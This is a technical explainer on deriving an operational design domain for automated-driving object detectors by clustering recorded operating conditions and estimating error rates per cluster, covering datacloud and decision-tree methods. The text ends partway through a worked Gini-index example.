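# Deriving an operational design domain from clusters of operating conditions to bound trust in automated perception

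## What an operational design domain is and why perception needs one

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design an automated system, such as certain roads, weather and hours of the day. The term comes from automated driving and is now also used in aviation. Developers make no promise about the system's behaviour outside its ODD. An ODD is important for perception, the part of the system that recognises cars, people and signs in sensor data, because perception software fails far more often in some conditions than in others.

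Object detectors, programs that draw a box around each car or person in an image and name it, can miss more cars at night than on clear days. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on images from clear days, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLOv8n, a small and fast detector, found 70% of the labelled cars on clear days and 52% at night. The larger YOLO11m went from 76% to 60%. YOLOv8n's drop was larger for buses, from 49% to 9%, though the night images contained only 57 buses, of which it found five.

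The day images came from one dataset and the night images from another, so some of the gap could be due to different cameras and streets. This is probably not the main cause for cars, because the fog and snow images came from the same source as the night ones, and YOLOv8n found about 72% of the cars in both, slightly more than on clear days. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkDriving*, removed the difference in place by driving a vehicle along the same routes on a closed test field by day and by night and matching the images to within centimetres. They give no daytime detection score, so a day-night gap can't be calculated from their figures, but the figures show how little training on daytime images helps at night. A general-purpose detector reached an average precision of 0.316 on cars at night (the score runs from 0 to 1, rising as the detector finds more cars and falling with false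 alarms). Its score fell to 0.166 after further training on daytime images from the same field. The retrained detector reached 0.550 when an enhancement model brightened the night images first.

An engineer can repair a weak detector or restrict where the vehicle relies on it. Most projects will do some of both, but no repair so far makes a camera equally good everywhere. After each repair, engineers must still decide in which conditions the vehicle may act on the detector's output. They usually record that decision in a written operational design domain (ODD).

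### Misperceptions, conditions and the standard definition

A perception component turns a system's sensor data into statements about the surroundings, and a misperception is a wrong output. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) count any output that differs from the true label as a misperception, but limit their experiment to cases where the detector misses an object that is present.

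Many misperceptions do no harm. A misperception is hazardous if it can lead to harm in the current driving situation. Whether a missed object creates a hazard depends on where it is and what the vehicle is about to do. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network that has never seen a certain type of sign ordering drivers to stop. The network fails to recognise the sign, and the vehicle drives on. If the network instead confuses the sign with a different one that also orders a stop, its output is also wrong, but the vehicle still stops.

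An operating condition is a measurable circumstance of use, such as rain intensity, visibility or time of day. Image contrast also counts, even though it is a property of the picture and only indirectly of the street, because the vehicle can measure it and it affects whether the detector works.

Some conditions limit the vehicle without affecting its perception. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, notes that bright sun at an oblique angle can make a camera ineffective, while water or ice on the road lengthens the stopping distance. A vehicle's ODD has to cover both kinds of condition. Records of detector errors will reveal the problem with low sun but not the one with ice, so a domain derived from perception data can only be part of the vehicle's full ODD.

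The engineering society SAE International sets the vocabulary of automated driving in its standard J3016, which defines the operational design domain (ODD) as "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Nearly everyone in the field accepts this definition, but it includes no method for finding the conditions and no test of whether a list of them is complete.

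### The world, the design and the present moment

Shakeri (2024) argues in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that the SAE wording lets engineers confuse distinct concepts, and he uses elementary set theory to separate them.

Start with everything the world can offer, which he calls the operational domain. Describe the world by *n* attributes, and let D₁ be the set of values the first attribute can take, D₂ the set for the next, and so on. The operational domain is then every possible combination of values:

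OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Two attributes, road type (motorway, regional or rural) and the presence of a pedestrian (yes or no), give six combinations. The ODD is the subset that satisfies a written specification. If the specification is "motorways only, and no pedestrians", one of the six combinations meets it. The current conditions are the attribute values at the vehicle's location, for instance a motorway with no pedestrian. They form a single point in the operational domain, and the point moves as the vehicle drives.

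Monitoring the ODD then means checking whether the current conditions satisfy the specification. ODD exit is the moment they stop satisfying it. If someone walks onto the motorway, the vehicle in the example leaves its ODD even if it stays in its lane.

Shakeri also distinguishes the ODD, which may contain infinitely many combinations of conditions, from its specification, a finite list of statements that will always leave something out. Under his basic convention, the system may operate at every value of any attribute the specification does not mention. A stricter convention is possible, but under this one a specification that omits image contrast allows operation at every contrast, including the levels at which the detector stops finding cars.

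A runtime monitor runs beside the perception component and signals when the vehicle should not use its output. One such monitor checks whether the vehicle has left the ODD. Salvi and colleagues built another, which predicts from the current conditions whether the detector is making a mistake. They intend it for use inside the ODD, to guard against errors that still occur there.

### How experts write an ODD, and what they miss

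*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts normally write the ODD by hand early in development. At that stage, few records exist of how the finished system performs.

Experts can work from published lists of operating conditions. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), also known as ISO 34503, sets requirements for a hierarchical catalogue of these conditions and for the format in which a developer uses it to define an ODD. The first edition, published in August 2023, was still current in August 2026. ISO intends the standard mainly for levels 3 and 4 on SAE's scale of automation, at which the system does the driving but only within limits. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so its ODD is unlimited. The British standards body BSI had published its own catalogue, PAS 1883, in 2020. BSI's *Operational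 design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in its vocabulary of automated driving, gives SAE's definition and refers readers to PAS 1883 for more detail.

The catalogues give different parties the same terms for describing conditions. According to prostep's *Fact Sheet*, ISO 34503 should let a manufacturer state minimum safety requirements and let operators and regulators refer to the same minimum set of attributes. The standard does not cover monitoring these attributes, however, so a developer could write a conforming ODD around a condition the vehicle cannot measure. Shakeri objects to the name "ODD taxonomy" because he thinks both documents list attributes of the operational domain, which are the same for every vehicle, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever its engineers change a sensor. Hawkins, who reviews several older catalogues, writes that none of them would claim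 to guarantee completeness.

Teams improvise a good deal in getting from the catalogue to a finished ODD. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 people at suppliers, carmakers, a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. All of them agreed with the SAE definition but complained that an ODD has no standard format. The interviews predate ISO 34503, which addresses at least that complaint. One interviewee started from use cases and searched for the conditions in which they arise. Another started from a first guess at the ODD, derived use cases from it, and adjusted each to fit the other, widening the ODD as the team learned what the system could do. The interviewees also said that people do not always label their assumptions about operating conditions as assumptions.

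Better formats and documentation would fix part of this, but combinations of conditions are harder to define. Christensen and colleagues point out that experts can often give the range of a single parameter easily, but that how parameters depend on one another is almost impossible to define beforehand, especially when weather is involved. Ten attributes with four values each make more than a million combinations, too many for an expert to review one by one, and a catalogue presents each attribute separately.

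Salvi and colleagues ran a public detector on images from a driving dataset, grouped the images by recorded conditions, and excluded two of the groups from their ODD. One excluded group combined clear weather, a city street and night with low brightness and low contrast. Clear weather, city streets and night driving all stayed in the ODD as separate entries, and only the combination was excluded. An expert reviewing a list of weather types would be unlikely to exclude "clear". The other excluded group, an overcast city street in the daytime at a particular brightness and contrast, is even odder. Both results come from one detector and one dataset, and another detector might well fail under different conditions. That dependence on the detector is a reason to doubt that anyone could have written these exclusions from general knowledge.

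Intuition can also be too cautious, as when fog seems an obvious condition to exclude. In fog, four of the five detectors tested by Mahin and colleagues lost less than 1% of their average precision on cars, but all five lost between 9% and 13% on pedestrians. Whether fog belongs in the ODD therefore depends on what the vehicle needs to detect, which can't be determined from a general list of weather types.

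Abrecht and colleagues describe a limit that even a very patient expert would face when describing operating conditions in words. Words such as "rain" and "intersection" pick out a coarse region of the world, while the detector receives pixels, which can be arranged in practically endless ways. Two streets with the same written description can therefore produce images of very different difficulty for the detector. Adding image measurements such as contrast to the description reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

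### Stating an intention and stating a measurement

A developer can use an ODD to state either an intention or a finding. As an intention, it describes the conditions the system will be built and tested for, such as daytime motorway driving, and it can be written before the system exists. The SAE phrase "designed to function" fits only this use well. As a finding, an ODD describes the conditions in which the system's measured reliability is good enough. Salvi and colleagues want an ODD of this second kind. They look for the set of conditions in which the probability of a hazard stays at or below a chosen limit, and they call those conditions suitable.

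A detector's intended domain can differ from its measured one. Engineers may design a detector for night driving and then find that it misses too many cars at night. The intended domain still includes night, but the decision whether to trust the detector on a dark street should rest on the measured domain, which excludes it. Under Hawkins's guidance, developers who cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the conditions they first defined may likewise need to restrict those conditions further.

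An ODD can also be derived from data without measuring reliability. Christensen and colleagues build the domain around recorded conditions that already count as inside it, and use any records known to lie outside to tighten the boundary. Their method captures dependencies between parameters that an expert would struggle to write down, and can incorporate new data as it arrives. But someone must first decide which records count as inside, and a record of normal operation is no evidence that the perception component was right at the time.

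Measurement still requires an expert. Abrecht and colleagues note that the ODD guides data collection, since engineers have to know roughly where the system will operate before they can send a vehicle out to record. In practice, an expert states a provisional domain, and engineers use measurements to remove parts of it or, with enough new recordings, add to it. The result holds only for the detector that produced the errors, so the engineers have to measure again after retraining.

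In outline, engineers derive a usable domain from recordings by first noting each image's operating conditions and the detector's errors on it. They group similar conditions into clusters, estimate how often the detector fails in each cluster, and accept the clusters whose failure rate is below a set limit. They then draw a boundary around the accepted conditions and write it down as rules that a person can read and a machine can check. The written domain becomes a premise in a safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. On the road, a monitor compares current conditions with the rules and signals when the conditions no longer satisfy them. Salvi and colleagues apply all of these steps except the last to driving images; they assume that a working monitor for ODD exit already exists.

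## Recording operating conditions alongside perception errors

Engineers derive an ODD from a table with one row for each image. Most columns record the operating conditions when the camera took the image. The last column holds a 1 if the perception component made an error and a 0 otherwise. The clusters, error rates and written rules all come from this table, so a wrong entry can lead to a wrong limit on where the vehicle may drive.

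Salvi and colleagues print one complete row. The image comes from BDD100K, a public collection of American driving videos.

| Weather | Scene | Time of day | Blurry | Low contrast | Brightness | Clearness | Contrast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | highway | daytime | no | no | 18.16 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 1 |

Human annotators supplied the first three entries, and the next five describe the image itself. The 1 at the end means the detector missed an object.

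One daytime entry looks wrong because its brightness is only 18.16, whereas the overcast daytime group that Salvi and colleagues exclude from their ODD has a brightness of 111.2. The entry's three image scores also match those of the excluded night group almost exactly. A mislabelled time of day or an error in the printed row seems more likely than the camera having been under a bridge.

### Labels from people

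*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection built from 100,000 forty-second videos uploaded by drivers. The frame at the tenth second of each video is labelled with one of six weather types, one of six scene types and one of three times of day. *Robust Onion* (2026) lists the weather labels as clear, partly cloudy, overcast, rainy, snowy and foggy, plus "undefined". The weather labels don't record intensity, so drizzle and a downpour get the same label.

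Salvi and colleagues started with 10,000 images and removed those with an undefined label, which left 8,753. The removed images, about one in eight, may well include some of the harder ones, since the image is often poor when an annotator can't make out the weather.

Finer labels take a lot of work. For *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026), three people independently labelled each of 503,875 images on 13 criteria, including weather intensity (low, medium or high), and a majority vote decided each label. This required about 1.5 million viewings.

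The boundaries between labels of this kind are also unclear. Yu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict their labels from the images, and it was right only about 50% to 60% of the time on weather and scene. Some of the errors are probably due to the network, which is old, but people would also disagree about where "partly cloudy" ends and "overcast" begins.

Without an annotator on board, a moving vehicle can use a clock in place of the time-of-day label and a map in place of the scene label, but it needs a sensor or a trained classifier to determine the weather.

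### Measurements from instruments

Limits on rain in millimetres per hour and visibility in metres mean the same thing on every vehicle. Salvi and colleagues mention both measures as possible columns, but their table has neither.

A traditional rain gauge funnels water into a small seesaw that tips after a fixed amount. The one in *Is it Raining Outside?* (2019) tips every 0.2 mm. Each tip takes six minutes in rain of 2 mm/h and two hours at 0.1 mm/h, so an image taken in rain can easily get a rain value of zero. A laser disdrometer, which detects individual drops, responds much faster but also has errors. In *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021), a disdrometer with an advertised accuracy of 5% gave readings closer to 400 mm/h when the researchers expected about 300.

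These gauges stand at fixed sites, but a vehicle needs a sensor it can carry. *Vehicles as sensors* (2018) tests windshield wipers as a rain gauge, comparing them with radar, gauges up to 2 km away and video from the vehicle. The lidar study instead estimates the rain rate from a roof-mounted laser scanner, a sensor that many automated vehicles already have. Its experiments in an artificial rain facility used rates of 15 mm/h and above, which is already heavy rain, so they do not show whether a lidar can tell drizzle from dry air.

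Visibility is harder still. Meteorologists define it as the distance over which the air dims a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If the air weakens light at a rate β per metre, the visibility V satisfies

e^(−βV) = 0.05, so V ≈ 3/β

Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street images with simulated fog, uses β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres.

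Airports measure visibility with human observers and commercial instruments. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) judges both unsuitable for automated driving, and notes that camera-based methods mostly sort visibility into bands dozens of metres wide. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) uses a pair of cameras to get actual values, estimating β and the brightness that fog adds to the image. For every method it compares, the relative error in that brightness grows as visibility improves, because thinner fog affects the image less.

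### Measures computed from the image

Brightness, contrast and blur take almost no effort to obtain because software computes them from each recorded image. The vehicle can run the same software on every frame while driving, which for an ODD is a large advantage over the other two sources.

The scores depend on the camera, however. Exposure, resolution and compression change them, so the same street may have a brightness of 18 on one camera and 30 on another. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a set of guidelines from French industry, recommends recording data with equipment as close as possible to what the system will use in operation. BDD100K falls well short of this because tens of thousands of drivers contributed to it.

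An image can also look poor to a person without causing the detector trouble, or look fine and cause errors. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) ran one unchanged person detector on images with 17 kinds of artificial damage, from families such as noise, blur, weather and compression. Family membership barely predicted whether two kinds of damage affected the detector in similar ways, scoring about 0.55 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Engineers who choose columns by how images look could therefore leave out a condition that matters, and only a comparison with the recorded errors would reveal it.

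### Conditions the vehicle cannot measure

A condition can limit a vehicle's use only if the vehicle can measure it while operating. ASAM, a standards body for the vehicle industry, therefore requires an ODD written in its OpenODD format to be measurable and verifiable for the attributes it names. PRISSMA, a French project, proposes a metric for each attribute in its catalogue.

A condition that is easy to record in testing is useless as a limit if the vehicle can't measure it while driving. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, generated images of pedestrians in a driving simulator, so they knew the exact weather, each pedestrian's distance and how much of the person was hidden. Distance is a good predictor of whether a detector will find a pedestrian, but if the detector misses one, the vehicle doesn't know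 the distance unless a second sensor, such as radar, supplies it.

Error rates in the table can mislead if the table and the vehicle use different sources for the same condition. For example, people might label the recorded images as rainy or dry, while the vehicle relies on a classifier that misses a quarter of the rain. The error rate for "dry" is then measured on streets that people call dry, but the vehicle will also apply it to many rainy ones. The safest remedy is to fill the column with the output of the sensor or classifier that the vehicle will carry.

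Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could recognise any condition an engineer can describe, without separate training for each. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this on 232 concepts, mostly signs, road markings and scenery, but also including 12 weather conditions. They collected ten images of each concept, gave the models the list of possible labels, and measured recall, the share of images for which a model named the right concept.

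| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The weather scores come from only 120 images, so the gap between Maverick and Gemini is about ten images. The wording of the question mattered more than the choice among the three best models. GPT-4o scored 0.40 when it received all the labels in one list, 0.73 when the researchers split the task among five "experts", each with definitions and reasoning steps, and 0.22 when it first had to name the type of road. The best version used more than 24,000 tokens of instructions per image and submitted each image five times. Running it on every frame would be too slow and expensive, though weather doesn't change from frame to frame.

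Real driving would probably be harder than this test, because the researchers picked images that show each concept clearly, mostly in daylight. They chose their best prompt on the same images they used to compare the models. They measured only recall, so the scores don't show how often a model reports rain on a dry road. On a second dataset with coarser categories, such as roads and buildings, Gemini found 98% of the labelled elements, but only 71% of its reports were correct.

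Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is not enough for a model to serve as the vehicle's only ODD sensor. They see more promise in offline work, such as checking a route in advance, where a person can catch mistakes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) compared more than 25 models on short sequences of driving images. The best reached 57% accuracy, but people managed only 65% under similar constraints, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the questions.

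### Deciding what counts as an error

The last column of the table needs a rule. Annotators draw a box around each real object, and engineers compare it with the detector's boxes. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU): the area that two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If the detector's box has the right size but sits to one side by a fraction *s* of its width, then

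IoU = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

Becker and colleagues accept a box that scores at least 0.5, which allows it to be off by a third of its width. Gerber and colleagues accept 0.25, which allows it to be off by 60%. The right threshold depends on what the system does with the box. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which concerns obstacle warnings for visually impaired or distracted pedestrians, counts an imprecise box as a success because the user still gets the warning. A car that must judge where to stop needs a more accurate position.

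The detector also attaches a confidence score to each box and reports only those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Becker and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.27 best balanced the two on clean images, while about 0.05 was best on heavily pixelated ones. An error column is therefore valid for only one threshold, and engineers who change it have to score the images again.

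When each image is recorded as one row, a single missed object can turn the row into an error, which makes a detector look worse on crowded streets. If a detector misses each object independently with a probability of 5%, an image with one object has a 5% chance of an error and an image with ten objects has about a 40% chance. Both groups that Salvi and colleagues exclude from their ODD are city streets, and crowding could be part of the reason.

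Counting only the misses that matter for safety gives a much lower rate. Salvi and colleagues call a miss hazardous only if the object lies in a marked region ahead of the vehicle. Their published results imply that, within their ODD, the detector missed something in roughly 40% to 47% of the validation images but made a hazardous miss in only about 0.4% to 0.6%. (Both are ranges because figures that should agree across their tests differ somewhat.) The hazardous rate is much more useful to a safety engineer, but it corresponds to only about ten images, far too few to show which conditions cause hazardous misses.

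Other scoring schemes keep all the objects but treat them differently according to risk. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) reports recall separately for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision, those that could collide with the vehicle and all the rest. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a street scene where a detector found five of nine objects, a recall of 56%. Two of the four missed objects were critical for safety, including a cyclist, so the scene's safety score is zero.

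All these rules assume that the annotators' boxes are right. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, one of whom suspected that annotators mark people less accurately on rainy nights than by day. If the annotator and the detector overlook the same person, the table records no error, and the detector appears more accurate in rain than it is.

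### Choosing which images to collect

Engineers need many images of every condition, including rare ones, to find clusters, but they need the conditions in realistic proportions to estimate how often the detector fails on the road. One set of images rarely serves both purposes. Cappi and colleagues let developers over-represent difficult situations in training data, but ask them to measure operational performance on data that follows the proportions expected in use.

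Gerber and colleagues used separate datasets for training, calibration and final evaluation. They drove a simulated vehicle through a town and used a standard detector, YOLOv3, to detect pedestrians up to 25 metres away. They learned the clusters from 1,204,119 rows of training data, in which they varied the weather uniformly, so that heavy rain appeared as often as light rain. For calibration, which sets each cluster's error rate, they used 402,040 rows with weather drawn at random from ten years of observations. The final evaluation used another 400,884 rows with weather drawn the same way.

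A dataset needs realistic proportions of operating conditions even within a single cluster. Suppose a cluster called "rain" contains drizzle, in which the detector misses 4% of pedestrians, and downpours, in which it misses 24%. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the measured miss rate is 14%. If nine out of ten rainy hours are drizzle, the rate on the road is 6%. A dataset with too few difficult cases can instead make the measured rate too low.

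Public datasets usually don't contain operating conditions in the proportions a particular vehicle will encounter. BDD100K has about as many night videos as day videos, which is useful for studying night driving but unlikely to match how much any given fleet drives at night. Engineers need records from a vehicle's intended area of use to estimate how often it will encounter the conditions in each cluster.

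Related images also need to stay together. Gerber and colleagues assigned whole simulated sequences to either calibration or evaluation because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a random split would have tested the estimates on near-copies of the images that produced them. Related images also make a dataset look larger than it is. The half-million weather images that three people each labelled come from 227 videos, or about 2,200 images per video, so a single foggy drive could add thousands of rows.

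## Grouping conditions into clusters that share a reliability

Almost every row in a table of recorded conditions is unique, because measurements such as brightness rarely repeat exactly. If only one image has a particular combination of conditions, the detector's error rate for that combination is either 0% or 100%, which is little help in predicting errors on the next drive. Engineers therefore pool similar rows into clusters and estimate one error rate for each cluster.

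Ideally, the conditions in a cluster resemble one another and the detector fails about equally often in all of them. These two goals can conflict. The datacloud method of Salvi and colleagues groups rows mainly by how similar their conditions are. The main alternative, the decision tree in an uncertainty wrapper, groups them by how often the detector fails.

### How a datacloud forms

Salvi and colleagues extend ALMMo, an algorithm that Angelov, Gu and Príncipe designed for data that arrives one row at a time (*Autonomous Learning Multi-Model Systems from Data Streams*, 2018). In the team's earlier work, *Adaptively Managing Reliability of Machine Learning Perception under Changing Operating Conditions* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2023), the vehicle uses learned effects of operating conditions to adapt its perception to the current conditions. The 2025 method instead uses such effects to describe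 the conditions in which an unchanged detector works.

Each row goes through the following steps:

1. The current model predicts from the row's conditions whether the detector made an error. The software compares this prediction with the recorded error and updates the model's running accuracy. Because the model has not yet learned from the row, the comparison is a fair test.
2. If the running accuracy has reached a level the developer chose, the software saves the model and notifies a person, who reviews the clouds. Otherwise training continues.
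3. The row joins an existing cloud or starts a new one.
4. If the row joined a cloud, the software updates that cloud's prototype, which is the mean of its members, and its width.
5. The software merges some clouds and removes others that contribute little to the predictions.

Engineers can start the process with their own prototypes, such as an image of a rainy street. When they retrain the detector, they can resume from the saved clouds instead of starting again.

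Salvi and colleagues describe step 3 only as a check of whether the row belongs to an existing cloud. Angelov and colleagues give an exact test, based on the average of all the rows so far. A row starts a new cloud if it is closer to that average than all the existing prototypes are, or farther from it than all of them. Any other row joins the cloud with the nearest prototype. If a row qualifies for a new cloud but lies within half a width of an existing prototype, the software moves that prototype halfway towards the row instead of adding a cloud.

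This test can group rows that have little in common. Suppose the only condition is brightness, the overall average is 70, and the two existing prototypes have brightness 60 and 20. The prototypes are 10 and 50 away from the average. A row with brightness 110 is 40 away, which is between those distances, so it doesn't start a new cloud. It joins the cloud at 60, even though that cloud may have no member nearly as bright. Salvi and colleagues' extended version might avoid this, but their description leaves this unclear.

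Another risk is that pruning could delete a cloud that a safety engineer would want to keep, such as a small cloud of foggy images. Angelov and colleagues remove a cloud if its average weight in the predictions falls below 0.1, and rare conditions naturally have a low average weight. For classification tasks they set the threshold to zero, which keeps every cloud. An engineer deriving an ODD should probably do the same and accept having more clouds to review.

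### Membership and the IF-THEN rule

Membership in a datacloud is a matter of degree. For a row with conditions **o**, its membership in cloud *k* is

μₖ(**o**) = 1 / (1 + ‖**o** − **p**ₖ‖² / σₖ²)

Here **o** is the list of the row's conditions written as numbers, **p**ₖ is the cloud's prototype, and ‖**o** − **p**ₖ‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The width σₖ measures how spread out the cloud is. Its square is the average squared distance of the members from the prototype, which the software computes as

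σₖ² = Xₖ − ‖**p**ₖ‖²

where Xₖ is the average of the members' squared lengths, the length of a row being its distance from zero. The software can update both Xₖ and **p**ₖ from their previous values and the new row, so it doesn't need to store the old rows.

A cloud of three images with brightness 100, 110 and 120 has a prototype of 110. Its squared width is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or about 67, so its width is about 8. An image with brightness 130 is 20 away from the prototype, so its membership is 1 / (1 + 400/67), or about 0.14. If it joins the cloud, the prototype moves to 115 and the width grows to about 11.

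Each cloud has a rule for predicting errors:

IF **o** ~ **p**ₖ THEN φₖ = aₖ₀ + aₖ₁o₁ + aₖ₂o₂ + … + aₖₘoₘ

The sign ~ means "belongs to the cloud around". The values o₁ to oₘ are the row's individual conditions, and the driving study has eight of them. The numbers aₖ₀ to aₖₘ are weights that the software learns from the recorded errors. φₖ is the rule's estimate of the error column, where 1 means an error and 0 means no error.

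The original algorithm weights each rule's output by the row's membership in that rule's cloud, then adds the results. If a row has memberships of 0.8 and 0.2 in two clouds whose rules give 0.3 and 0.9, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. Angelov and colleagues round this to the nearest whole number, 0, so the model predicts no error.

The recorded errors determine the weights in these rules, but in the original algorithm they don't affect which cloud a row joins. A cloud therefore groups similar conditions, but the detector may not be equally reliable across them. If the detector works at brightness 40 and fails at 20, one cloud can contain both brightness levels. The cloud's rule can reflect the difference, because φₖ varies with brightness, but a single error rate for the cloud would hide it.

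Distance also depends on the units. Two prototypes in the driving study have brightness 18.167 and 111.2, contrast 2.18 and 3.284, and clearness 0.12 and 0.48. In raw units, brightness contributes about 8,650 to the squared distance between them, contrast 1.2 and clearness 0.1. Without rescaling, the software would in effect sort images by brightness alone. Angelov and colleagues rescale their data in some experiments, while Salvi and colleagues don't mention doing so. Anyone repeating the method should first put the columns on comparable scales and record how, because the choice of scales determines the clouds.

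### Ten clouds from driving images

Salvi and colleagues tested the method on the 8,753 fully labelled BDD100K images, using 6,127 to learn the clouds and 2,626 for validation. The perception component was yolov5x6, a publicly available object detector that they did not modify. Each row held eight conditions (three human labels and five image measures) and the error entry.

The software started with no prototypes and produced ten clouds, numbered 0 to 9. The rules for eight of them predicted reliable behaviour. The published details of five prototypes are:

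| Cloud | Weather | Scene | Time of day | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | city street | night | unreliable |
| 2 | overcast | city street | dawn or dusk | reliable |
| 6 | clear | city street | daytime | reliable |
| 7 | overcast | city street | daytime | unreliable |
| 9 | snowy | city street | daytime | reliable |

Cloud 1's unreliability is easy to explain, because its prototype is very dark and has little contrast. Cloud 7, an overcast city street in the daytime, is harder to explain, because its prototype is much brighter and has more contrast. A clear city street in the daytime was reliable, but overcast weather can't be the whole explanation, because the overcast cloud at dawn or dusk was also reliable, and so was the snowy one in the daytime. Salvi and colleagues offer no cause, and they print image scores only for the two unreliable prototypes, so a reader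 can't check whether image quality distinguishes cloud 7 from cloud 6.

"Reliable" is also a weaker label than it sounds. If Salvi and colleagues round predictions as the original algorithm does, a cloud counts as reliable whenever its rule gives a value below 0.5, so the detector only has to miss nothing in more than half of the images. This would explain how it could still miss something in over 40% of the validation images inside an ODD made of reliable clouds. A 50% error limit is very lenient, and a safety engineer would want to choose the limit deliberately.

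Judging from the ODD that Salvi and colleagues wrote, none of the ten prototypes has rainy or foggy weather, and the only scenes are city streets and highways. BDD100K has labels for rain and fog, so any such images in the training data must have joined clouds whose prototypes show different weather. This can easily happen when the software averages labels. There is no natural midpoint between "clear" and "rainy", so the software has to turn the labels into numbers and back, and the study doesn't describe how. If the software reports the most common label, a cloud with four clear images for every three rainy ones has a "clear" prototype, and an engineer who reads only the prototypes would not know that the cloud contains rain.

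Cloud 1's image scores nearly match those of the single row that Salvi and colleagues print, which would be an odd coincidence if the prototype were the mean of many images. The published prototype may be a real image close to the mean, or the cloud may have very few members. The size of each cloud would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't give it.

The ten clouds could also depend on the order in which the software received the images, since each image changes the clouds that the next one is compared with. Angelov and colleagues shuffled the data, repeated their classification experiments 30 times and reported averages. Salvi and colleagues describe only one trained model. Before excluding a condition such as an overcast street in the daytime, an engineer should rerun the method several times on shuffled images to check that a similar unreliable cloud keeps appearing.

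### Counting members when a cloud has no edge

Estimating a cloud's error rate requires deciding which images belong to it. Salvi and colleagues divide the number of errors in the cloud by the size of its support, which they define as all conditions with a membership above zero. But their membership function never reaches zero. It is 0.5 at one width from the prototype, 0.1 at three widths and about 0.01 at ten. The support as printed therefore includes every possible condition for any cloud with a width above zero.

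Read literally, the definition would give all ten clouds the same members and the same error rate. The study treats the clouds as having different rates, so its software must do something else. Most likely it assigns each row to the nearest prototype, as Angelov and colleagues do. Each row would then belong to exactly one cloud, and the boundary between two neighbouring clouds would lie halfway between their prototypes.

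Assigning a row to the cloud where its membership is highest can put it in a different cloud than assigning it to the nearest prototype, because membership also depends on width. Suppose a row is 2 units from the prototype of a narrow cloud with width 1, and 3 units from that of a broad cloud with width 3. The narrow cloud's prototype is nearer, but the row's membership is 0.2 in the narrow cloud and 0.5 in the broad one. A third option is to count each row partly towards every cloud, in proportion to its membership. This keeps the clouds fuzzy, but it obscures the number of independent observations behind each rate, which we need to compute a confidence bound.

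Any of these rules can work if the engineers estimate the error rates with the same rule the vehicle uses to assign its current conditions to a cluster. Otherwise the vehicle will apply an error rate measured on one set of conditions to a different set.

### The decision tree in an uncertainty wrapper

An uncertainty wrapper is software that runs around an existing model and estimates the probability that each of the model's outputs is wrong, without needing access to the model's internals. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the idea with traffic sign recognition as the example. One part of the wrapper estimates whether the vehicle is outside the area of intended use, for instance from its GPS position. Another part measures conditions that affect input quality, such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree uses these measurements to sort each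 input into a cluster with a known error rate.

The tree repeatedly divides the recorded rows in two, and the groups left at the end are its leaves. Each leaf is a cluster. CART, a standard algorithm for growing such trees, chooses each division so that errors and correct outputs end up as separate as possible. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers*, for example, measures that separation with the Gini index, which for a group with a share *p* of errors is

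G = 2p(1 − p)

The index is 0 when the rows are all errors or all correct, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are evenly mixed.

In an invented example of the procedure, a detector misses 200 of 1,000 pedestrians. A radar measures each pedestrian's distance, and a sensor detects whether it is raining.

| | Up to 15 m | Beyond 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 missed of 500 (10%) | 90 missed of 300 (30%) |
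| Rain | 10 missed of 100 (10%) | 50 missed of 100 (50%) |

Before any division, *p* is 0.2 and the index is 0.32. Dividing by distance gives 600 near pedestrians with 10% missed and 400 far ones with 35% missed. The average index, weighted by group size, is then

0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.455 = 0.290

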